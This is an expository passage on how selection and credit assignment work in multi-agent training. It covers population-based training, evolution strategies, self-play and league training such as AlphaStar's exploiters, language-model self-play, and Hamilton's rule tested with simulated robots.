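### How an agent gets credit for a team's win

An agent can win because its partner is good. Changing partners solves most of this problem. Suppose agent i adds aᵢ to its team's result and its partner adds aⱼ:

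result = aᵢ + aⱼ + luck.

Over many games with random partners, an agent's average result approaches its own contribution, aᵢ, plus the average contribution of a partner. The average partner contribution is nearly the same for every agent, so the difference between two agents' averages approaches the difference between their own contributions. The remaining variation due to partners shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so after 100 games it is about a tenth of what it was after one.

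Jaderberg and colleagues used ratings instead of plain averages. They adapted the Elo system from chess by adding up the ratings of a team's members:

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_blue − R_red)/400)),

where R is a team's total rating. They looked for the ratings that best fit all the results at once. A win beside a strong partner therefore raises an agent's rating less than the same win beside a weak one. This matters because the matchmaking favoured players of similar strength and so did not choose partners entirely at random.

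Scoring by team results can remove a social dilemma even though the algorithm still copies single agents. An example is the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, played in a large population where a share p of the partners cooperate. The trainer can score each player by its own points or by the pair's total.

| Score | Cooperator's average | Defector's average | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
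| Own points | 3p − 1 | 3p | −1 |
| Pair's total | 2p + 2 | 2p | +2 |

When an agent's fitness is the pair's total score, it includes both the cooperator's loss (c) and its partner's gain (b), so cooperating raises fitness whenever b is larger than c. In capture the flag, an agent gives up points but no fitness when it guards the base while its partner scores. By West and colleagues' definitions, this is mutual benefit, not altruism.

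In capture the flag, selection acts on individual agents but is based on a team score. The two teammates always get the same result, so in a single match fitness differs only between teams. But each team lasts for one match, and the algorithm never copies a pair. An agent's rating averages over many partners, so its chance of becoming a parent depends mainly on its own contribution.

Averaging hides anything that two particular agents do well only together. Adding up ratings also assumes that two copies of a good player make a good team. An agent that only defends may win often beside attackers and get a high rating. The formula would then predict that two such agents form a strong team, although neither would ever fetch a flag. The algorithm drew four different agents for each game, so an agent played beside a near-copy of itself only if one of them had recently overwritten the other. The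 results therefore contained little evidence that could correct the prediction.

### Simulated football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used almost the same method for two-against-two football in a physics simulator. They trained a population of 32 agents and drew all four players of each match uniformly at random, without matching them by strength. A team's rating was the average of its members' ratings. When an agent's expected win rate against another randomly chosen agent fell below 47 per cent, it copied all of that agent's weights. For each setting, it kept its own value or took the other agent's with equal probability, so its settings, unlike its weights, came from two parents.

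The agents received rewards for goals and small, frequent rewards for running towards the ball and for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal. PBT adjusted the weight of each reward. At first every agent chased the ball. Later the reward for running towards it became less important, teammates spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. The researchers also tested passing by placing two opponents in front of the player with the ball and a teammate to one side. In 100 trials early in training, the agent made no successful passes with the teammate on the left and 31 with the teammate on the right. Much later in training, the same agent made 76 and 56.

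The experiment cannot show that selection for team wins produced the teamwork. Both teammates received the same reward for a goal, so learning within each agent already favoured passing. A clean test would need a second population in which agents were copied according to the goals they scored themselves, and Liu and colleagues did not train one.

They did check for something like hitchhiking by running one version of the experiment three times. The learning rate of the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, tended to fall in all three runs. The learning rate of the part that chooses actions evolved less consistently, so they concluded that the critic's rate mattered more for performance.

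Their matches also exposed a weakness of ratings. Among ten teams trained earlier, team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its games against B, B did so in 71.1 per cent against C, and C in 65.3 per cent against A. Yet Elo ranked B first and A fifth. When results form a cycle like this, an agent's fitness depends on which other agents are in the population, and its rating can rise just because the population contains many agents of a kind it beats.

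*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) based fitness on Nash averaging, which weights opponents so that extra copies of one strategy do not affect the ranking. Leagues instead add frozen opponents and exploiters. The study also drew two agents for each match instead of four. If each agent supplied a whole team, all teammates were copies of that agent, and the team's score was also the agent's score.

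### Evolution strategies

In an evolution strategy there is only one parent network. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, revived the method for large networks. If θₜ stands for the parent's weights in round t, the next parent is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ).

The algorithm draws n random vectors, ε₁ to εₙ, each with one number per weight. Variant i has the weights θₜ + σεᵢ, where θₜ is the parent's weights and σ sets the size of the perturbation. Each variant plays an episode and gets a score Fᵢ. The algorithm then moves the parent's weights in the direction of each perturbation in proportion to its score, with α setting the step size.

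For example, suppose there is one weight and two variants, with σ = 0.1 and perturbations of +1 and −1. If the first variant scores 5 and the second scores 3, the weight changes by α × (5 − 3)/(2 × 0.1) = 10α, which is α times the slope of the score between the two variants.

To make this practical, Salimans and colleagues tested perturbations in opposite pairs, as in the example, and replaced scores with ranks so that one extreme score could not dominate a round. The computers could regenerate each other's random numbers, so they only needed to exchange scores. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes.

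The perturbations average about zero, so the sum in the formula is proportional to the covariance between score and perturbation. This covariance is the selection term of the Price equation, and Frank lists this algorithm among those that follow the equation. Unlike PBT agents, the variants do not learn, so they have no learned changes to pass on. Selection also cannot use up the variation, because the algorithm draws new variants around the parent with the same σ in every round. In PBT, each act of copying removes one line of descent, so the agents can become too similar.

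### Why robust networks win

The formula follows the slope of the variants' average score, which can differ from the slope of the parent's own score. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that this difference matters. The formula can favour a parent whose variants all score fairly well over one that scores very well itself but does very badly when its weights change slightly.

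Suppose the score depends on a single weight and has two peaks. At distance x from the peak, the score is 10 − 200x² near the first and 9 − 10x² near the second. The average of x² over the variants is σ². With σ = 0.1, the variants average 10 − 2 = 8 around the first peak and 9 − 0.1 = 8.9 around the second, so the lower, flatter peak gives the higher average. The sharper peak gives the higher average only if σ is below about 0.07.

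One of Lehman and colleagues' test landscapes is a hill with a small hole at the top, and the score inside the hole is zero. With a σ of 0.16, the evolution strategy placed the parent in the hole, because most of the parent's variants then landed on the high ground around the hole. With a σ of 0.002, the strategy stopped at the edge of the hole, as an ordinary slope-following method did.

They found the same tendency in networks with about 167,000 weights that controlled a walking humanoid. They trained ten networks with an evolution strategy, ten with a genetic algorithm that copied the best 5 per cent with small mutations, and ten with TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. All thirty walked about equally well. They then made 1,000 randomly changed copies of each network and compared the copies' median score with the original's. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly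 more of their performance than the others, even when the genetic algorithm's networks were changed only by the smaller amounts used in their training.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, a 2020 reply, proves that with enough variants the update approaches a finite-difference estimate, which measures a slope by comparing scores at different points. The two papers are compatible because the proof uses the same perturbations for both methods, while Lehman and colleagues compared large perturbations with tiny ones. The gap between the method's estimate and the parent's own slope depends on σ. According to *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025), this gap shrinks with σ² on smooth problems, but a smaller σ also makes the estimate noisier.

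### Is the cloud of variants a group?

Under the Price equation's definitions, the method is not group selection, even though it raises the average score of a cloud. Each round has only one cloud, so the between-group term is zero, and the whole change comes from differences between variants within the cloud. The variants also do not interact, so each would get the same score if it were the only one.

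Robust networks win because the algorithm scatters the next round's variants around the new parent, and a parent on a sharp fitness peak produces mostly poor variants. Lehman and colleagues cite a similar result for self-copying computer programs. At high mutation rates, a type that reproduces more slowly can outcompete a faster one if mutations harm it less, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest". This effect requires heritable differences and mutation, but no benefit to a group.

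A trainer could turn clouds into competing groups by running several parents at once and overwriting the parent of the worst cloud with that of the best. Letting the variants play against each other would also change the analysis, because a variant could then score well at the others' expense and the average could fall. (If all players in a game share one perturbation, they are copies of each other, and the outcome depends on their relatedness.)

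### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models that have billions of them. Most researchers had assumed that the method could not work at that scale. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) considered pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It found that some earlier methods for language models, which tried a single direction of change per update, were unsuitable for pretraining because that stage needs large populations. Its own method can give every text in a batch a different variant of the model, which makes populations larger by orders of magnitude.

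Some applications rely on a variant needing only one score for everything it does. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about its own knowledge. An evolution strategy can work across two separate inputs like this, unlike standard gradient methods. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained with evolution strategies to models trained with reinforcement learning by whether they solve a mathematics problem at least once in several attempts.

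In these studies the variants work alone, so the selection is among individual variants. A trainer could apply the same formula to the score of a team of language models. As in the prisoner's dilemma above, whether that favoured helpful behaviour would depend on whose payoffs went into the score and how similar the teammates were.

### Single rules or whole rule sets

The choice between scoring parts and scoring wholes is older than these methods. In the 1970s John Holland developed learning classifier systems, which control an agent with a set of if-then rules and improve those rules with a genetic algorithm. In the Michigan approach, named after Holland's university, individual rules compete with each other. A rule that only helps a later rule succeed would receive no reward, so Holland made each successful rule pass part of its reward back to the rules that had acted before it.

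In the Pittsburgh approach, which goes back to Stephen Smith's work around 1980, whole rule sets compete. A rule does well if its set does well, so there is no need to assign credit to individual rules. But a useless rule can survive in a good set, just as a free-rider can survive in a winning team when a trainer copies whole teams.

The table compares these systems with the methods above.

| Method | Unit scored | Unit copied | What the algorithm replaces | Level of selection |
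|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT, agents training alone | Agent | Agent, with weights and settings | A weak agent | Individual |
| PBT, capture the flag | Team, converted into a rating for each agent | Agent, with weights, settings and internal rewards | A weak agent | Individual |
| PBT, football with four random players | Team, converted into a rating for each agent | Agent's weights and about half its settings | A weak agent's weights and some settings | Individual |
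| Evolution strategy | Variant | No single variant; the parent moves towards the better ones | The parent | Individual, within one cloud |
| Classifier system, Michigan | Rule | Rule | A weak rule | Component |
| Classifier system, Pittsburgh | Rule set | Rule set | A weak rule set | Individual |

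## Self-play and league training

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent gets better as it does. Chess and Go programs reached superhuman strength this way. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write the method as a loop with a single step:

vₜ₊₁ = a version of vₜ that does better against vₜ.

Self-play on its own has one line of descent, in which each version replaces the last. No agents compete for places in the next round, so there is learning but no selection between agents. Each version is tested against the one before it, so the designer does not have to supply a series of tests.

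Self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent, because a copy of the agent is always an even match. An agent that already wins 99 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent learns little from playing more of them, since few changes to its play affect the result.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Beating the previous version guarantees progress only if the game is transitive, meaning that each agent has a single level of skill and the more skilful agent tends to win. Let φ(v, w) be how well v does against w, with positive values if v tends to win. In a transitive game there is a rating f such that

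φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating. An agent that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its predecessor each time.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give a smooth version, the disc game, in which an agent is a point on a disc and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Against a copy of itself, an agent at (v₁, v₂) improves fastest by moving in the direction (v₂, −v₁). This direction is at a right angle to the line from the centre to the agent, so self-play with small steps moves the agent clockwise around the centre. The agent beats every version of itself from the last half-turn and loses to the versions from the half-turn before that.

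In zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some agents exactly offset its losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, and the simulated football game in which the teams' results formed a cycle has both parts.

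### Keeping old opponents

One remedy is to save past versions of the agent and keep playing against them. In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against all of them equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting mixture of versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average.

The drawback is that most of the games are easy wins. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore chose opponents by difficulty. If agent A wins a fraction x of its games against a past player B, the probability of drawing B is

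P(B) = f(x) / (sum of f over all candidates).

The function f has two versions. The default, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, gives the most weight to the opponents that A finds hardest, and a larger p increases their share of the weight. The other, f(x) = x(1 − x), gives the most weight to opponents near A's own level, which helps an agent that is losing too often to learn anything.

For example, suppose an agent wins 95 per cent of its games against nine past opponents but only 20 per cent against a tenth. Its win rate averaged across the ten opponents is 87.5 per cent, which hides a serious weakness.

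| How the algorithm chooses opponents | Share of games against the tenth |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 10% |
| x(1 − x) | 27% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | 64% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | 97% |

When all opponents are weighted equally, an agent can raise its average win rate while ignoring a rare opponent that beats it, so weighting opponents by difficulty pushes the agent towards beating all of them. Vinyals and colleagues compared these methods in a simplified version of their experiment. They rated each agent against a fixed set of test opponents and measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

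| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by pure self-play learned quickly but forgot how to beat some of their old versions. Training only against past versions reduced the forgetting but slowed learning. Combining the two methods gave the best results on both measures.

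### The AlphaStar league

Vinyals and colleagues built these methods into a league to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases, without seeing the whole map. Each player chooses one of three races with different units. Many strategies beat some opponents and lose to others, so the game has a large cyclic part.

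All the agents started from networks trained to imitate people on 971,000 recorded games. The league then trained twelve agents at once for 44 days. From time to time it saved a frozen copy of an agent and kept it available as an opponent. By the end the league had created almost 900 such players.

The agents had three roles. Main agents were the ones the researchers wanted to use. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. All three learned from wins and losses, but main agents also received some reward for following strategies taken from human games. The roles differed mainly in the following rules.

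| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, weighted by difficulty; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or past versions of them if the exploiter wins too rarely | All past players, weighted by difficulty |
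| When the league saves a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every frozen copy | With a 25% chance after each frozen copy |

The finished main agents played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. This ranking does not show that the agents were hard to exploit, because opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaStar could not study it and return with a plan to beat it.

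The better evidence about exploiters comes from a comparison on one map with one race. The researchers measured the rating of the main agents and how well the whole league did against other leagues when each league used its best mixture of players.

| League | Rating of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
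| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters improved results on both measures, but each new role also meant training more networks, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

In the full league, main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that main agents became harder to exploit. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains some of the difference, but most of the cycling still seems to have happened among the exploiters, while the main agents improved steadily.

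The exploiters also need enough training after each reset. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to rebuild the league with less computing power, reports that one training period of the original length would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* instead gives exploiters specific goals, which made them much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses.

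### Do exploiters compete or serve the league?

Exploiters can be seen as competitors whose selfish play the designer has put to use. They can also be seen as part of a division of labour within the league, in which they sacrifice their own survival so that the population produces better main agents, a little like sterile workers in an insect colony.

The second description fits some of the facts. A main exploiter that succeeds is reset to the imitation network and serves only as an opponent, while the main agents keep everything they learn. Leagues with exploiters also do better than leagues without them.

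But an exploiter's training does not reward it for improving a main agent. If an exploiter finds a trick that the main agents cannot learn to stop, repeating it teaches them nothing but still wins games, so the exploiter learns to use it more. If the main agents do learn to stop it, the exploiter's reward falls. By West and colleagues' definition, the exploiter's behaviour is not cooperation, because training does not favour it for its benefit to the main agents. The first description is therefore better. The designer makes the competition useful by choosing who plays whom, and by resetting each exploiter before it can spend the whole run on one trick.

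The league also does not select between agents as PBT does, by copying strong agents over weak ones. Each of the twelve agents continues as one agent whatever its results, so all have the same fitness. The selection term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and the agents' traits change through learning and resets, which belong to the transmission term. An exploiter that wins quickly adds more frozen copies to the league, because it does not have to wait for the time limit, and main agents play more often against the frozen players that still beat them. But frozen players have no descendants, so their success cannot build up over generations.

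What the league passes on is therefore uneven:

- Main agents keep their weights, including whatever they learned from losing to exploiters.
- League exploiters keep their weights after three frozen copies in four, on average.
- Main exploiters pass on no weights to their successors. Their strategies survive only in frozen copies and in the main agents' defences against them.

A division of labour could evolve at the level of the league only if there were several leagues and the better ones left more copies. Vinyals and colleagues trained only one full league, though they compared smaller leagues with different roles. Other researchers have since reused the design. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), for example, builds on the same three roles. If reusing an old design counts as heredity, as Hendrycks suggests, this is a loose form of selection between leagues. But people carry it out between projects,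 and it acts on the rules of a league, not on the agents' weights.

Researchers can also score a whole population without selecting among populations. Balduzzi and colleagues did this because a single agent's strength means little in a purely cyclic game. They scored one population against another by the expected result when each plays its best mixture of agents. Vinyals and colleagues used the same measure for their leagues. It could serve as fitness in a process that copied whole leagues, but neither study ran such a process.

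Outside zero-sum games, the definition of exploitation also matters. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), exploiters learn to raise their own payoff against a learning rule, but the algorithm weights them in later training by how much the rule loses to them. These two criteria are equivalent in a zero-sum game but can differ greatly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are as before, with b = 3 and c = 1, and the target copies its opponent's last move. An exploiter that maximises its own payoff will mostly cooperate, because both players then get 2 per round. One that minimises the target's payoff will defect, which soon leaves both with 0.

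### Which opponents make an agent robust

*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) tested nine rules for who trains against whom. In some populations, every agent played every other. In others, each agent played only itself, only the next agent in a ring, only the agents it was currently beating, or only those it was losing to. The populations were small and played variants of rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops between battlefields.

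They found that agents that focused on stronger opponents became harder to exploit, because they had to counter many strategies that beat them. Agents that focused on opponents they already beat became better exploiters because they could specialise, but they risked getting stuck on weak opponents.

Balduzzi and colleagues show why a population may need some specialists. In rock-paper-scissors, training each agent against the opponent that beats it makes all three more alike. Rock, for example, becomes more like scissors when it trains against paper. Training each agent against the opponent it already beats moves them apart. An algorithm that did this produced stronger populations than self-play in Colonel Blotto and a related game. AlphaStar's league used both kinds of pressure. Its main agents concentrated on opponents that beat them, while resets pushed exploiters towards new strategies.

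These results carry over only partly to harder games. In StarCraft II, Garnelo and colleagues trained populations of four agents without exploiters or frozen copies, and measured the best agent's average win rate against a set of test opponents. The rate was 47 per cent when all agents played each other, 44 per cent with self-play and only 30 per cent with the ring, although the ring had worked well in simple games. The method that trained agents on their strengths reached 43 per cent, but its population collapsed onto a single dominant agent.

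Adding more agents does not guarantee variety either. *PopGen* (2026) used a cooperative game in which two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks, and ran self-play in five groups of four separate runs. Only one group covered all four landmarks, and in another all four runs settled on the same one. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) found that larger populations tended to behave more diversely, but that training with diverse partners improved performance in only some of the games tested.

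An agent can also have a good average score and still be easy to exploit. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model wrote game strategies as computer programs. When it received no information about its opponents, its programs earned a good return of 135 against a population of other strategies, but had an exploitability of 614. Showing the model only one opponent could cause a similar problem, because it might write a program that beat that opponent and few others.

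Training against exploiters that keep learning usually makes agents harder to exploit. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measures exploitability on a scale where 1 is a fair outcome and 6 is what an exploiter gets from an unprotected group. Training against a growing pool of learned exploiters reduced exploitability to between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for training against one fixed greedy opponent. These figures depend on the exploiter used for the test. When competition for the resource was high, an opponent that always claimed it got more than the trained exploiter did.

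League training can also leave simple weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter in which leagues and similar methods made agents more robust. People could still beat those agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

A league needs some weak players if it is meant to train an agent to exploit them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of its own past versions and deliberately flawed opponents, such as players that are too aggressive or too cautious. A league of only strong players gives an agent little practice at recognising such mistakes.

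### Self-play with language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. The games were zero-sum, so the two copies could not both gain by cooperating, as they could in a prisoner's dilemma. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved from an average of 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although it had trained only on games. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised its average to 39.7 per cent. Models that had already had more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, improved by 2 percentage points.

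Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The trained model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. The self-play model won between 50 and 52 per cent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign that its opponent was steadily improving. A model that cycled through strategies without improving overall could produce the same win rate, so the reasoning tests are stronger evidence of progress.

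Self-play between language models can fail in ways that self-play in board games does not. When the SPIRAL model was trained without a correction for the different chances of winning in each role, it stopped writing out its reasoning and its test scores fell. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which models kept getting better at the rules while their strategy stopped improving. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because free text lacks the rules that limit what a player can do and settle who has won in a board game.

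The problem is worse when a model also writes the tasks it answers, as in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025). *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a similar loop with programming problems and finds that the filter controlling which problems enter training matters most. Without the filter, training collapsed permanently regardless of the reward.

Some remedies from games also work here. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes Digital Red Queen, in which a language model writes small programs that fight inside a simulated computer, and each new program must compete against all the earlier champions. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) reports that no model dominated in a pool of eight competing on mathematics problems. All four of the methods it tested for choosing opponents beat training a single model, although choosing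 the hardest opponents helped least.

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) combined self-play with PBT. It trained four "teachers" that wrote programming problems and four "students" that solved them. Each was a small set of extra weights attached to the same frozen language model. Students received reward for correct answers. A teacher received more reward the more often its student failed, but none if the student never succeeded, which discouraged impossible problems. The algorithm matched teachers with students much as AlphaStar's league matched its agents. Every ten steps, it replaced the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered copies or combinations of the best.

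A single model that both set and solved the problems was soon solving almost all of them. By step 100, it was writing programs as trivial as multiplying a number by three. In the population, the teachers' problems became more complex throughout training, and the students alternately fell behind and caught up. The population averaged 27.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test made of recent programming contest problems, while the single model scored 17.3 per cent. On seven mathematics tests, the population averaged 38.2 per cent and the single model 34.1 per cent. Each member received as much training as the single model, so the population used about eight times as much in total.

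Most of this gain probably does not depend on selection. One teacher and one student, with no rivals to copy, beat the single model on most tests, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two jobs matters most. But selection does act on individuals in the larger population, unlike in AlphaStar's league, because teachers compete with other teachers for places and students with other students. A teacher's rating rises when students fail its problems, but its fitness does not include how much students learn from them, which is what the researchers want from a teacher.

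## Relatedness between agents and Hamilton's rule

Selection can spread a trait that lowers its carrier's fitness if the agents that benefit tend to carry the trait too. Under Hamilton's rule, published in 1964, this happens when rb > c, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. Relatedness here means how much more alike two interacting agents are in the trait than two agents drawn at random, whether the similarity comes from common ancestry or something else.

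### Relatedness as a statistical association

Hamilton first calculated r from family trees, and from 1970 he treated it as a statistical association. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, use the standard definition for pairs,

r = Cov(z, z′) / Var(z),

where z is 1 if an agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and z′ is the same number for its partner. With only two types, r is the difference between two probabilities: the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, minus the chance that a defector's partner does. If these are 70 per cent and 30 per cent, r is 0.4.

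The rule follows from the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If a share p of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)p and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The average payoffs are therefore

- cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c;
- defector: b(1 − r)p.

The difference in expected payoff between cooperators and defectors is rb − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators do better if r is above one third. The share of cooperators, p, cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether they are common or rare.

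Relatedness can also be negative. An agent in a small population cannot be its own partner, so a random partner is, on average, slightly less like it than the population as a whole. *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* (Grafen and Archetti, 2008) gives relatedness in a well-mixed population of N as −1/(N − 1). With this value, Hamilton's rule gives defectors an advantage of c + b/(N − 1), which matches the earlier count of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

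Copying does not necessarily raise r, because r measures how similar partners are relative to the rest of the population. If PBT makes the whole population more alike, partners resemble each other more, but so do agents drawn at random. When every agent is identical, Var(z) is zero and r is undefined.

The threshold stays fixed only if costs and benefits add up. Suppose two cooperators who meet each get an extra benefit D. The cooperators' advantage becomes

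rb − c + D[r + (1 − r)p],

which depends on p. Van Veelen treats the last term as a second benefit with its own kind of relatedness. With b = 3, c = 1, D = 1 and r = 0.2, cooperation spreads only if more than a quarter of the population already cooperates.

### What makes agents alike

An agent that PBT has just overwritten has the same weights as its new parent, so the two are alike in every trait. *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages*, a study of farming communities in China, points out that relatives by descent are about equally related across the whole genome, so selection among them can build adaptations that depend on many interacting genes. This matters for PBT because almost any useful behaviour in a neural network depends on many weights.

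Matchmaking can make partners similar without common descent. When Wang and colleagues grouped agents by how much they had recently cleaned, partners were similar in cleaning but not necessarily in other traits. Relatedness (r) can therefore be high for one trait and near zero for another.

In multi-agent learning, one network often controls several agents to save computing power. Agents that share weights in this way may still behave differently. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, describe giving such a network a label for each agent as part of its input, so that it can learn a different policy for each one. If a single network controls every agent in training, there is no wider population to compare them with.

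Sharing rewards changes what agents learn from without making them more alike. Suppose each agent receives its own payoff plus a fraction s of its partner's. If cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, it changes the agent's reward by sb − c. This resembles Hamilton's rule with s in place of relatedness, but the designer chooses s, and it has the same effect even when the two agents have nothing in common.

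### Robots that share food

Biologists can rarely measure b and c in nature. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set b, c and r in advance, so their experiment could have contradicted the rule.

They simulated small wheeled robots in groups of eight. Each group had eight food items in an arena 50 centimetres square, and the robots had to push the items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 weights controlled each robot. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept or shared each item it delivered. A robot got c points for keeping an item. If it shared the item, it got nothing and the other seven robots divided b points equally.

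Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. A robot's chance of being a parent was proportional to the points it had received, including any from items that others shared. Helping therefore earned the helper no points, and the algorithm did not score groups. It selected parents from the whole population and mixed their offspring into new groups.

The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. For example, if a group has three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third, 14 of the 56 ordered pairs of groupmates are clones of each other, so r is 0.25.

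| Clones in each group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 |

The experiment combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, giving 25 treatments. Each treatment had 20 separate populations, which evolved for 500 generations. At the start, the robots had random weights and shared about half of the items they delivered.

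In every case, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. When r equalled c/b, average sharing stayed close to one half, but the populations diverged. The standardised variation between them was 0.204, compared with 0.018 when r was above the threshold and 0.015 when it was below. This would be expected if selection were neutral at exactly that point.

The result is impressive because the simple form of the rule assumes that mutations have small, independent effects, and the robots' mutations often did not. In two treatments the researchers examined closely, over 40 per cent of medium-sized mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter. The effect of a mutation also depended on the robot's other genes in nearly 60 per cent of cases.

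Each item was worth the same no matter how many other items the group had shared, so the experiment did not test Hamilton's rule in cases where benefits depend on how many agents help. The robots also started in random positions and could not remember each other, which kept them from directing help to their clones.

### Clones and strangers

In Waibel and colleagues' robots, a single output controlled sharing. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, studied robots that had to work out how to help. Two simulated robots searched for food in the same arena, and occasionally one got stuck. It could free itself, but did so five times faster if its partner came close and stayed there, which left the partner less time to eat.

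A robot's fitness was the amount of food it ate itself. Each of the 100 robots in a population worked with a clone of itself in one condition and with random partners in the other. The researchers ran each condition ten times for 500 generations. To find out how much help was accidental, they also measured how often robots freed a partner they could not see.

| Partner | Helping rate, partner visible | Helping rate, partner invisible |
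|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.151 | 0.039 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.042 |

Robots paired with clones evolved to stop eating and help their partners, while those paired at random evolved to keep away from a stuck partner, probably because collisions were harmful.

André and Nolfi then gave robots with random partners a memory of how often their partner had helped them. Reciprocity did not evolve by itself in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations. However, robots that the researchers had bred to return help could spread once they were common enough, and helping persisted when the researchers added about one such robot per generation. Turning a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 mutations, and the first of them lowered fitness. Robots with a partial tendency to help sometimes followed their partner around instead of eating. When partners were clones, even a small improvement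 in helping could raise fitness immediately.

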